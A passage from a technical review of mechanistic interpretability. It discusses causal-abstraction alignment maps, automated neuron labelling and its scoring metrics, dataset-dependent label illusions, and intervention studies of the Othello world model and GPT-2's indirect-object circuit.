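For example, if the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1, then D1 is 1 because the first two bits match, and D2 is same(1, 0) = 0. The recoding gives same(1, 0) = 0, which is correct because the last two bits differ. The recoding is reversible, since applying it twice restores D1 and D2, so it qualifies as an alignment map. Under that map, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm.

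It is harder to say whether the circuit "has" B2. The circuit clearly carries the information, but its output depends only on D2, so overwriting D1 does not change the answer. To imitate setting B1 to 1, a researcher has to fix D1 at 1 and also replace the rule for D2 with same(a3, a4), which amounts to rewiring the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues accept that this operation gives real control over the circuit, and that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They also acknowledge a strong intuition that the circuit doesn't solve the task this way, which they trace to what people expect from a good explanation. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing the shapes, then the faces, then the two results, people expect the child to still solve it when arrows replace the faces. There is less reason to expect this of the recoded circuit, because it has no separate step that compares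 the second pair.

### With no limits on the map, every algorithm fits

That recoding needed only one logic gate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The interventions are restricted to values that some input, or some earlier swap, would produce, which is also how researchers run these tests. The theorem needs five conditions:

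| Condition | What it requires | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with finite texts | Inputs made of real numbers, as in the equality task |
| No merging of inputs | Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | Networks with narrow layers |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | In theory, language models with large vocabularies |
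| Enough room | Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Algorithms with too many steps for the network |
| Correct performance | The network gives the right answer on every input | Any model that makes mistakes |

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the condition against merging inputs if their weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a trained equality network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

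The proof builds φ as an enormous lookup table. If the inputs can be listed, so can the activations they produce at a layer. A single coordinate can take any real value, and there are more real numbers than any list can hold, so φ can give each activation its own number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and a researcher who knows the table can use that coordinate to work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.

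The network must still give the right answers after a swap, when the coordinates come from different inputs, usually in a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. For each new combination, the proof defines the inverse of φ to give an unused activation from which the network produces the same answer as the algorithm. There are always enough unused activations, because small changes to an activation that clearly favours one answer don't change the answer, and even a tiny region around that activation contains more points than any list.

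In the equality task, such a map would turn "true" into "false" after the right swaps without finding any place where the network stores B2. The map itself would contain the algorithm's answers, and the network would only have to output them.

This problem affects general schemes as well as single labels. The algorithm in the theorem can have as many variables as the network has room for, so one unrestricted map could label hundreds of components at once and pass every swap test. The number of labels a scheme assigns is therefore evidence for it only if something limits the form of its rule.

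### What happens when researchers train the maps

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training on a limited number of examples may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. The simplest left the neurons unchanged, others were linear, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with several layers.

On the trained equality network, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear maps scored close to perfect at every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the variables are easier to find early in the network than later. More worryingly, the most complex maps scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

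The same thing happened with language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of four sizes on working out who receives something, as in the earlier example of Mary, John and the drink. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models (160 million and 410 million parameters) learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size aligned perfectly with the algorithm. The two smaller models could also be aligned with it after full training, though less accurately than their randomly initialised versions.

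For the largest model, they also tracked the maps' scores during training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

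The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, because its last condition requires correct answers. Such models can still score perfectly because the score counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its own wrong answer. After a swap, the inverse of φ can produce an activation that leads to any answer the algorithm requires. Strictly speaking, the algorithm is not an abstraction of a random Pythia model, because their outputs differ when there is no swap. Checking beforehand that a model can do the task would rule out these cases, but a model that passes could still be matched to a wrong algorithm.

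Sutter and colleagues calculated the scores on swaps they had kept out of training, so the maps for random models passed a held-out test of the same kind and had not merely memorised their training examples. Passing such a test is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, at least for flexible maps. The learned map scored poorly on a harder test, in which the sentences contained only names that were absent from training.

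One algorithm, which copies the first object into its inner variable and does all the comparing at the end, scored about 50% with every type of map, even the non-linear ones. The non-linear map fitted more than 99% of its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but it couldn't fit them when there were 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small to separate activations that the network had pushed close together. At the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same values of B1 and B2 were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values.

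Geiger and colleagues take this difficulty as a sign that the maps in the theorem are contrived and very hard to find. That seems right for the copying algorithm, but training easily found high-scoring maps for the other algorithms and for random language models. Considering only maps that training can find therefore rules out some false alignments, but not all.

### Many explanations even with simple maps

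*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ruling out very strange maps leaves a single explanation, using networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. The first network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These always give the same answer but use different intermediate values, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

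The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. In one search, Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then labeled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

In another search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found perfect mappings for both algorithms, 159 in total, even counting only those that no other mapping made redundant.

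As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

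Some of this multiplicity is harmless. The count of 85 circuits can include circuits that differ only by an unnecessary connection. Two circuits can also both be real if each can perform the task alone, as with the backup heads in the Mary and John example. The hundreds of labellings of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they assign different computations to the same neurons.

Rival labels are also unusually easy to find for XOR, because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a label has few cases to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Large language models perform far more than four tasks, which may reduce the number further, but nobody can search them exhaustively to check.

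Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Physicists describe the same mechanical system in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms and make identical predictions, and a researcher who only wants to predict and control a network could also accept several explanations. An auditor usually can't, because if two mappings pass the same tests but only one labels a component "deception", the auditor needs to know which label to believe.

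*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that alignments aren't unique, so it builds limits into its definition of a representation. Linear maps must be able to recover the network's output from each layer's representation, and these maps can't enlarge the activations they act on. This stops a map from amplifying a faint trace of information into a variable.

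But linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that they can find "parasite features", which link features that have no causal connection in the model so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The intended variable may still exist elsewhere in such a model, in a non-linear form that the search can't find.

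### What each restriction assumes

If unrestricted maps make every algorithm fit, a researcher has to restrict them. The most common choice is to allow only linear maps, usually because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information stored in linear form. In the largest Pythia model, the linear score rose with the model's ability, which is consistent with this reasoning. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they can't justify the inference formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

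Nobody knows how often the linear assumption fails. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation and its position in the magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. This is a milder exception because, although no single direction captures the day, a linear map can still isolate the plane containing the circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causal variable in a truly non-linear form, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

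A single alignment can't settle this disagreement, because a linear search assumes linear storage. The search may fail because the network stores the variable non-linearly, or succeed by finding a parasite. Part of the reason to trust a linear alignment for one variable is therefore that other variables, in this network or similar ones, have turned out to be linear. The label thus depends partly on a general claim about how networks encode information.

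Allowing non-linear maps but preferring simple ones doesn't remove this dependence. In the Pythia experiments, a limit of one or two layers would have excluded many of the false alignments that eight layers allowed. But nobody has a principled way to set the limit, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A limit strict enough to exclude variables the network doesn't use may also exclude some that it does. Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or how many bits it takes to describe, but never agreed on a solution.

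Simplicity also depends on the starting point. In the example with bits, someone who starts from D1 and D2 needs one gate to obtain B2, and someone who starts from B1 and B2 needs one gate to obtain D2, so neither version is simpler in itself. To call a map simple, a researcher has to assume that some coordinates, usually the neurons or weighted sums of them, are the natural ones for the whole network. Choosing the smallest circuit also failed to single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject another explanation.

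One can also prefer simple algorithms to simple maps. Geiger and colleagues point out that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, so a compact algorithm is more likely to describe what a network has learned. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns learning in general and gives little evidence about whether a particular network found the compact solution.

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on predicting what a network will do with new kinds of input. The researcher trains the map, then tests it unchanged on inputs that differ from the training examples in some important way, such as sentences with new names. This test requires no assumption about whether the network stores the variable linearly. It can also expose a lookup table, because there is no reason to expect a map fitted to particular examples to work on different ones. There is some evidence that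 linear alignments can predict behaviour on altered tasks.

A map can fail the test on new names because it was wrong from the start, or because the network handles those names by a different mechanism. A success supports the label only for the kinds of input the researcher tried. Applying the label to other kinds of input requires a reason to think that the network treats them the same way, and Geiger and colleagues say that this requires some understanding of how the network learns.

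Researchers therefore can't judge a single alignment only by whether its swaps succeed. They also need either a general assumption about how the network encodes information or tests on new kinds of input. They can test one label at a time, but the tests justify a label only for the range of inputs they cover. The general assumption falls far short of a translation scheme. Knowing that a network stores its variables linearly isn't enough to determine what each direction means, and a researcher can accept linear storage for one group of features without accepting it for all. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect linear storage, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between tasks and between types of system.

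## Testing labels against what activates a component

A label such as "legal clauses" predicts which inputs will activate a component, so the simplest test is to compare that prediction with the actual activations. This tests only the first of Harding's claims, that the component carries information about the property. Interventions are needed to test whether the network uses that information. But comparing predictions with activations seems to require nothing from the rest of the network, so if any label can be justified entirely by itself, a label tested this way should be.

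### How researchers write and score a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which set the pattern for later work. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes their method. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activations marked, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

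They then scored the description by simulation. GPT-4 used only the description and some excerpts to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Most labels scored poorly. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and it fell in deeper layers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counted roughly 1,000 labels that reached 0.8, or 0.33% of the total, though a later audit counted about 1,700, or 0.6%. Some of the low scores reflect neurons that mix several concepts, but they were also partly due to GPT-4's limitations. OpenAI's summary of the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that people still wrote better labels.

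Sparse autoencoders raised the number of features to label into the millions, which made simulation too expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a cheaper procedure and tried it on autoencoders for two open models. For each feature, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label from 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, that activated the feature. They estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

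Their two main scores use yes-or-no questions instead of predictions of exact activations. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage, and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. A label that names the right word but ignores the context the feature requires can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. For one feature, the label "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another feature's label, which covered almost any noun, scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test.

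Fuzzing scores also correlated better than simulation scores with human ratings of 81 labels (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.60). But the raters judged how well a label described particular passages, so they couldn't tell whether it also fitted thousands of passages that left the feature inactive.

The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many weaker ones. Labels written from the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A researcher who both writes and scores a label using only the strongest activations won't see that it misses weaker ones.

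No single score has become standard. In their November 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf call simulation the most widespread automatic test and list eleven studies that use it or a close variant, four of them from 2025. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still described the procedure of Bills and colleagues as the dominant framework. Other recent studies use detection and fuzzing, or standard classification measures, and Feldhus and Kopf expect combining several kinds of score to become the norm. They also warn that a high simulation score may partly reflect the simulating model's own skill at spotting patterns.

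### A label that is too broad

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000,000 tokens through a model, and a feature fires (is active at all) on 1,000 of them. The researcher labels the feature "years". The label fits 5,000 tokens, including 900 of the 1,000 on which the feature fires.

The label fits 900 of the feature's 1,000 firings, so its recall is 90%. But the feature fires on only 900 of the 5,000 tokens that the label covers, so the label's precision is 18%. Of those 5,000 tokens, the feature may respond only to years in the 1980s. If the narrower label "years in the 1980s" covers 1,000 tokens, including the same 900 firings, it should score clearly higher on a good test.

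| Score | "Years" | "Years in the 1980s" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of firings that the label fits | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy over all tokens | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| Accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens | 95% | 95% |
| Correlation on the same half-and-half sample | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation over all tokens | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.30 | 0.90 |
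| Overlap: tokens in both groups, divided by tokens in either | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Precision: share of the label's cases that fire | 18% | 90% |

The first four scores barely distinguish the labels. Recall does not count the 4,100 years on which the feature stays silent. Accuracy counts them, but they have little effect on the score because another 994,900 tokens are neither years nor firings. The half-and-half samples include too few of them to show the label's error, since only about four of 1,000 randomly chosen non-firing tokens would be years.

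Researchers often use such samples to save money. Bills and colleagues mixed excerpts containing top activations with random ones. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. They say that detection measures precision as well as recall because it includes passages that don't activate the feature. But it measures precision only for that sample, where half the passages activate the feature, while in ordinary text almost none do. Detection is slightly more likely to catch the error than the table suggests, because a whole passage is more likely than one token to contain a year.

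Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scores fall when a label is made too narrow or too broad. They paired each unit they took from image and language models with its correct or best label. In one test, they narrowed the label by randomly removing half of the inputs it covered. In the other, they broadened it by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. They accepted a score only if it fell for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests.

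Making labels too broad never lowered recall. It lowered correlation for 99.9% of units on a plain random sample, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations. Five scores passed: F1, overlap, correlation on a plain random sample, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The failures were worst for units that rarely fire. For units active on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall fell when labels were too broad. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce features that rarely fire, so the choice of score matters most for them.

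In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, using neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, plain correlation reached 0.88, recall 0.67 and correlation on the mixed sample 0.66. So the samples that take less work also lead to worse choices between labels. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because a score can change in response to random damage and still miss a subtler error.

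Low precision sometimes comes from a flaw in the dictionary rather than the label. A feature can fail to activate on cases its label covers because a more specific feature activates on them instead, an effect known as feature absorption.

### An audit of GPT-4's best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured how often neurons fired on text that fitted their labels, and how often the labels fitted text on which the neurons fired. They drew 300 neurons at random from those whose labels had looked most successful, scoring at least 0.8 in simulation. For the first measure, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each into a sentence. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. For the second, they searched a large body of text for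 passages on which each neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label fitted.

The 300 GPT-4 labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Randomly paired labels and neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. But the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday, did not fire on one about Thursday, and fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The simulation score did not predict which of these 300 labels were accurate, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

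Huang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 if the test includes equal numbers of each year. The simulation score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

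The audit used a strict threshold, counting any activation above zero as a firing. GPT-4 had written the labels from only the five strongest excerpts, and Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 covered most of the top activations. Some of the missing recall therefore probably comes from weak activations that nobody had tried to describe. Weak activations can't explain the precision errors, because a neuron that doesn't fire on "Thursday" under this threshold has no activation there at all.

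Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons with similar labels would do better together. A linear probe trained on 16 such neurons raised F1 to 0.73, but a probe on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69. Almost any group of that size apparently carried enough information about the concept, so the labels did little to help find that information.

### Statistical tests in image networks

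Researchers who label image networks can often use pictures whose contents people have already listed. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, used 50,000 images from 1,000 classes, such as types of truck, and added 473 broader categories. Their method searches these concepts, and combinations of them using AND, OR and NOT, for the one that a neuron detects best.

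They measure this by drawing one image x without the concept and one image y with it. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that the neuron is more active on the second:

AUC = P(f(x) < f(y)),

where f is the neuron's activation. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron can't tell the two kinds of image apart. The score has a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the concept made no difference to the activations. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the method's own labels were all below 0.005.

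This AUC would show that the label "years" is too broad, because the feature doesn't fire on most years and the score would be only about 0.59. But a label that is too narrow can still score well. If the feature fired on every mention of 1984, the label "1984" would score almost 1 even if those mentions accounted for only a tenth of the firings. Bykov and colleagues noticed this and added a minimum size for the concept. For one neuron, a combination of three vehicle types that covered 0.3% of images scored 0.96. A broader label, roughly "trucks and recreational vehicles but not pickups", covered 0.7% and scored 0.92. The broadest, which included public transport and most motor vehicles, covered 1.6% and scored 0.82. The researcher has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more general label.

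The method did fairly well on neurons whose correct label was known. It identified the correct class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three image classifiers, compared with about 19% for an earlier method called Network Dissection.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tested labels on images that had not been used to choose them. They examined the 64 neurons in one layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly or not at all. A program then used a method called concept induction to search about 2 million categories taken from Wikipedia for the label that best separated the two groups. Finally, they typed the label into Google Images and ran the results through the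 network.

The researchers counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, and 20 neurons had a confirmed label. On held-out images, 19 of the 20 were significantly more active for their own label than for other labels. In one case, 91% of crosswalk images activated the neuron labelled "cross_walk", compared with 29% of other images. The researchers describe these percentages as the share of images that activated the neuron above 80% of its maximum, but the average activations they report are much too low for that. In later work, they list the same first-round percentages for any activation above zero.

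Statistical significance is a weak requirement here. The neuron labelled "lid, soap_dispenser" fired on every image for that label and passed the test with a p-value below 0.00001, but it also fired on 80% of the images for other labels. Passing the test means that activations differ between the two groups of images, which isn't enough to show that the neuron can be used to find soap dispensers. The test also assumes that the researcher chose the label beforehand, so a low p-value is weaker evidence if the label was selected through a long search on the same images.

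*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) gives each label an error margin, the share of images without the labelled object that still activate the neuron. With the activation threshold set at a fifth of the neuron's maximum, the margin for "buffet" was 12.4%. The paper concludes that a detection of a buffet would be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but this doesn't follow. If 10 out of 1,000 images show a buffet, at most 10 detections can be correct, while the neuron will fire on about 123 of the other 990 images, so more than nine in ten detections would be wrong. This is the same mistake as trusting the label "years" based on a balanced sample.

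Combining neurons helped more. The best single "skyscraper" neuron activated for more than half of the images without skyscrapers. All four neurons whose labels mentioned skyscrapers activated together for only 13% of those images, but for 81% of the images with skyscrapers. Several labels together can therefore be more reliable than any one of them alone, although here each neuron had to be labelled first.

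A newer method, from *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), generates images from a proposed label and measures how often they strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron, the rate was 26% for the label "small round beards" and 98% for "curly dense coat", so the researchers rejected the first. Across a layer of one network, their labels averaged 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method they tried. Part of this lead comes from discarding labels that fail the same check. On output neurons, where the correct class is known, the new method's labels were about as close to the truth as those of the earlier method.

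Generated images can also show whether examples of the label activate the neuron (precision), but not what else activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests favour labels that are too narrow.

### When the dataset changes the label

Even a label with high precision and recall may hold only for the text that the researcher used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes this problem with neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated the neuron strongly suggested that it encoded song titles, or perhaps the grammar typical of sentences about them. In other datasets, the pattern disappeared. The researchers found the same problem elsewhere in the model and advised others to use more than one dataset.

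The top examples for a component are only the strongest in that dataset. If a neuron responds to a mixture of properties, a dataset with many song titles may have no better match for that mixture than a song title. More examples from the same source would only confirm the song-title label, as with the "airplane" neuron.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less of a threat for neurons that promote one particular next token, because the token gives the neuron a stable function in every context. Its experiments also used the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of them, which is better evidence than agreement within one dataset. But the paper accepts that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one type of text.

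Error margins also depend on the dataset. When Dalal and colleagues moved from Google Images to a collection of photographed scenes, many of their margins fell, but the one for "buffet" rose from 12.4% to 25.8%. The choice of text can even affect whether a feature fires at all, and so whether there is anything to label. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large dictionary never fired on 10 million tokens of web text, compared with only 1% on text closer to the model's training data.

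### Truth probes and negated sentences

Probes can also match the wrong property. A hypothetical example shows how some of the accurate truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested could fail on negated statements. Suppose a probe has learned only which words usually occur together. It will classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Japan" as false, so it will look like an excellent truth detector on such statements. But it will also classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false. If half of the statements contain a negation, its accuracy will drop to 50%. Testing it on more statements without negations would not reveal the problem.

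One remedy is to train the probe on both affirmative and negated statements, which rules out any direction that depends only on word association. Negation then no longer tests the probe on something new, so the researcher needs another kind of sentence to test it, such as two claims joined by "or".

A failed probe shows that high accuracy on simple statements was not enough to justify the label "true". The model may still have a general representation of truth, perhaps in a layer the researcher didn't examine.

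### What the test of one label depends on

This kind of evidence can be strong for many labels. If a feature fires on nearly all feminine pronouns and almost nothing else, in several kinds of text, the label "feminine pronouns" is a good description of when it fires. A researcher can establish that without a theory of the network or labels for every other feature. But Heap and colleagues showed that even a network with random weights can pass this test, so a label may describe nothing that the network has learned, even if it accurately describes what activates the feature.

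The researcher still has to decide which other inputs to test. Dalal and colleagues tested each neuron on images found by searching for the other neurons' labels. Of these images, 29% activated the "cross_walk" neuron, including pictures of central reservations, roads and fire hydrants. If all the other labels had named kitchen equipment, "cross_walk" might have looked almost perfect. Random contrast cases avoid this dependence on the other neurons' labels, but they are usually too easy, and Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work.

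A label's score is also more informative when compared with the scores of other labels. "Cross_walk" had the highest score in its search, 0.994, but "bushes, bush" scored 0.993, and almost half of the images found with "bushes, bush" activated the neuron. The search covers only the concepts on its list. If the list contains "airplane" but not "shiny tube with horizontal bars", "airplane" will get the highest score whichever of the two the network detects.

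Testing one label requires a set of alternatives and some view of which inputs matter. For most labels, this is much less than a translation scheme, because the test doesn't need a rule that assigns meanings to unlabelled states. A list of likely confusions is enough, and people can add to it whenever they think of a new one. Testing the label "true" requires more, because its contrast cases come from logic. Logic determines how the reading of a sentence must relate to the reading of its negation, so the test can't begin until researchers have one rule for reading both.

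## Testing labels and circuits by intervention

Researchers need interventions to find out whether a network uses what a component encodes, because comparing a label with the component's activations can't show this. Millière and Buckner take their standard from the philosophy of science, where X directly causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Researchers can make such changes exactly in a neural network, while neuroscientists can only approximate them.

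### Editing the board in an Othello network

In Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of 20 million random games. The transcripts listed only the squares played, such as E3, and included no boards or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

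Non-linear probes could predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the square as being in a different state. They repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers partly restored the original board.

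If the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The researchers counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised patterns from the training games can't easily explain this result.

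So the network uses the information the probe reads, but "black" and "white" were poor labels for it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75% to 99.6%. They could also flip a disc by adding a single direction to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors.

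Edits therefore succeeded under both pairs of labels, "black" and "white" as well as "mine" and "yours". This is expected because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one pair into the other. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that they need a simpler probe and that some attention heads attend only to one player's moves. The choice matters in practice because a researcher looking for a fixed direction that means "black" would find one whose meaning reverses every turn.

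The board also explains only part of how the network finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies them before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses shortcuts that work when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors. An intervention can therefore show that a component contributes to the output without showing that the network has no other way to produce it.

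The encoding doesn't seem unique to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

A circuit assigns roles to many components at once. The most studied example is the circuit behind the sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The small language model GPT-2 small ends it with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this algorithm to 26 attention heads of seven kinds:

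| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first and passes on its position |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction | At the second "John", uses that copy to locate the first |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
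| Negative name mover | Attends to a name and makes it less likely |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names and checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Then they looked for heads that influenced the ones they had found.

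Testing the labels took further experiments. For "name mover", the researchers calculated what each head with that label would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name's position or the name itself. When they patched in activations from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different place, the model's preference for the right name fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore pass on the repeated name's position and hardly anything about which name it is.

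To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages over the three-name sentences. This removes information about which name is repeated but preserves what all the sentences share, such as that a name comes next. They measured performance by logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The full model M had an average logit difference F(M) of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

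A circuit C is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. It is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of its heads, meaning that the circuit and the model behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. A circuit is minimal if removing any of its heads changes the score, even if only after certain other heads are removed. Each head contributed at least 1% of the original score.

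Faithfulness alone is a weak requirement, because a circuit can come close to the model's score while leaving out heads that matter. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score. Yet when the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

The scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality don't depend on the labels, so swapping the names of two kinds of head in the table would leave all three unchanged. These tests show that the heads matter, but the evidence for what each kind of head does comes from separate experiments, and it is uneven. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and that they don't understand what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

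### Later tests of the same circuit

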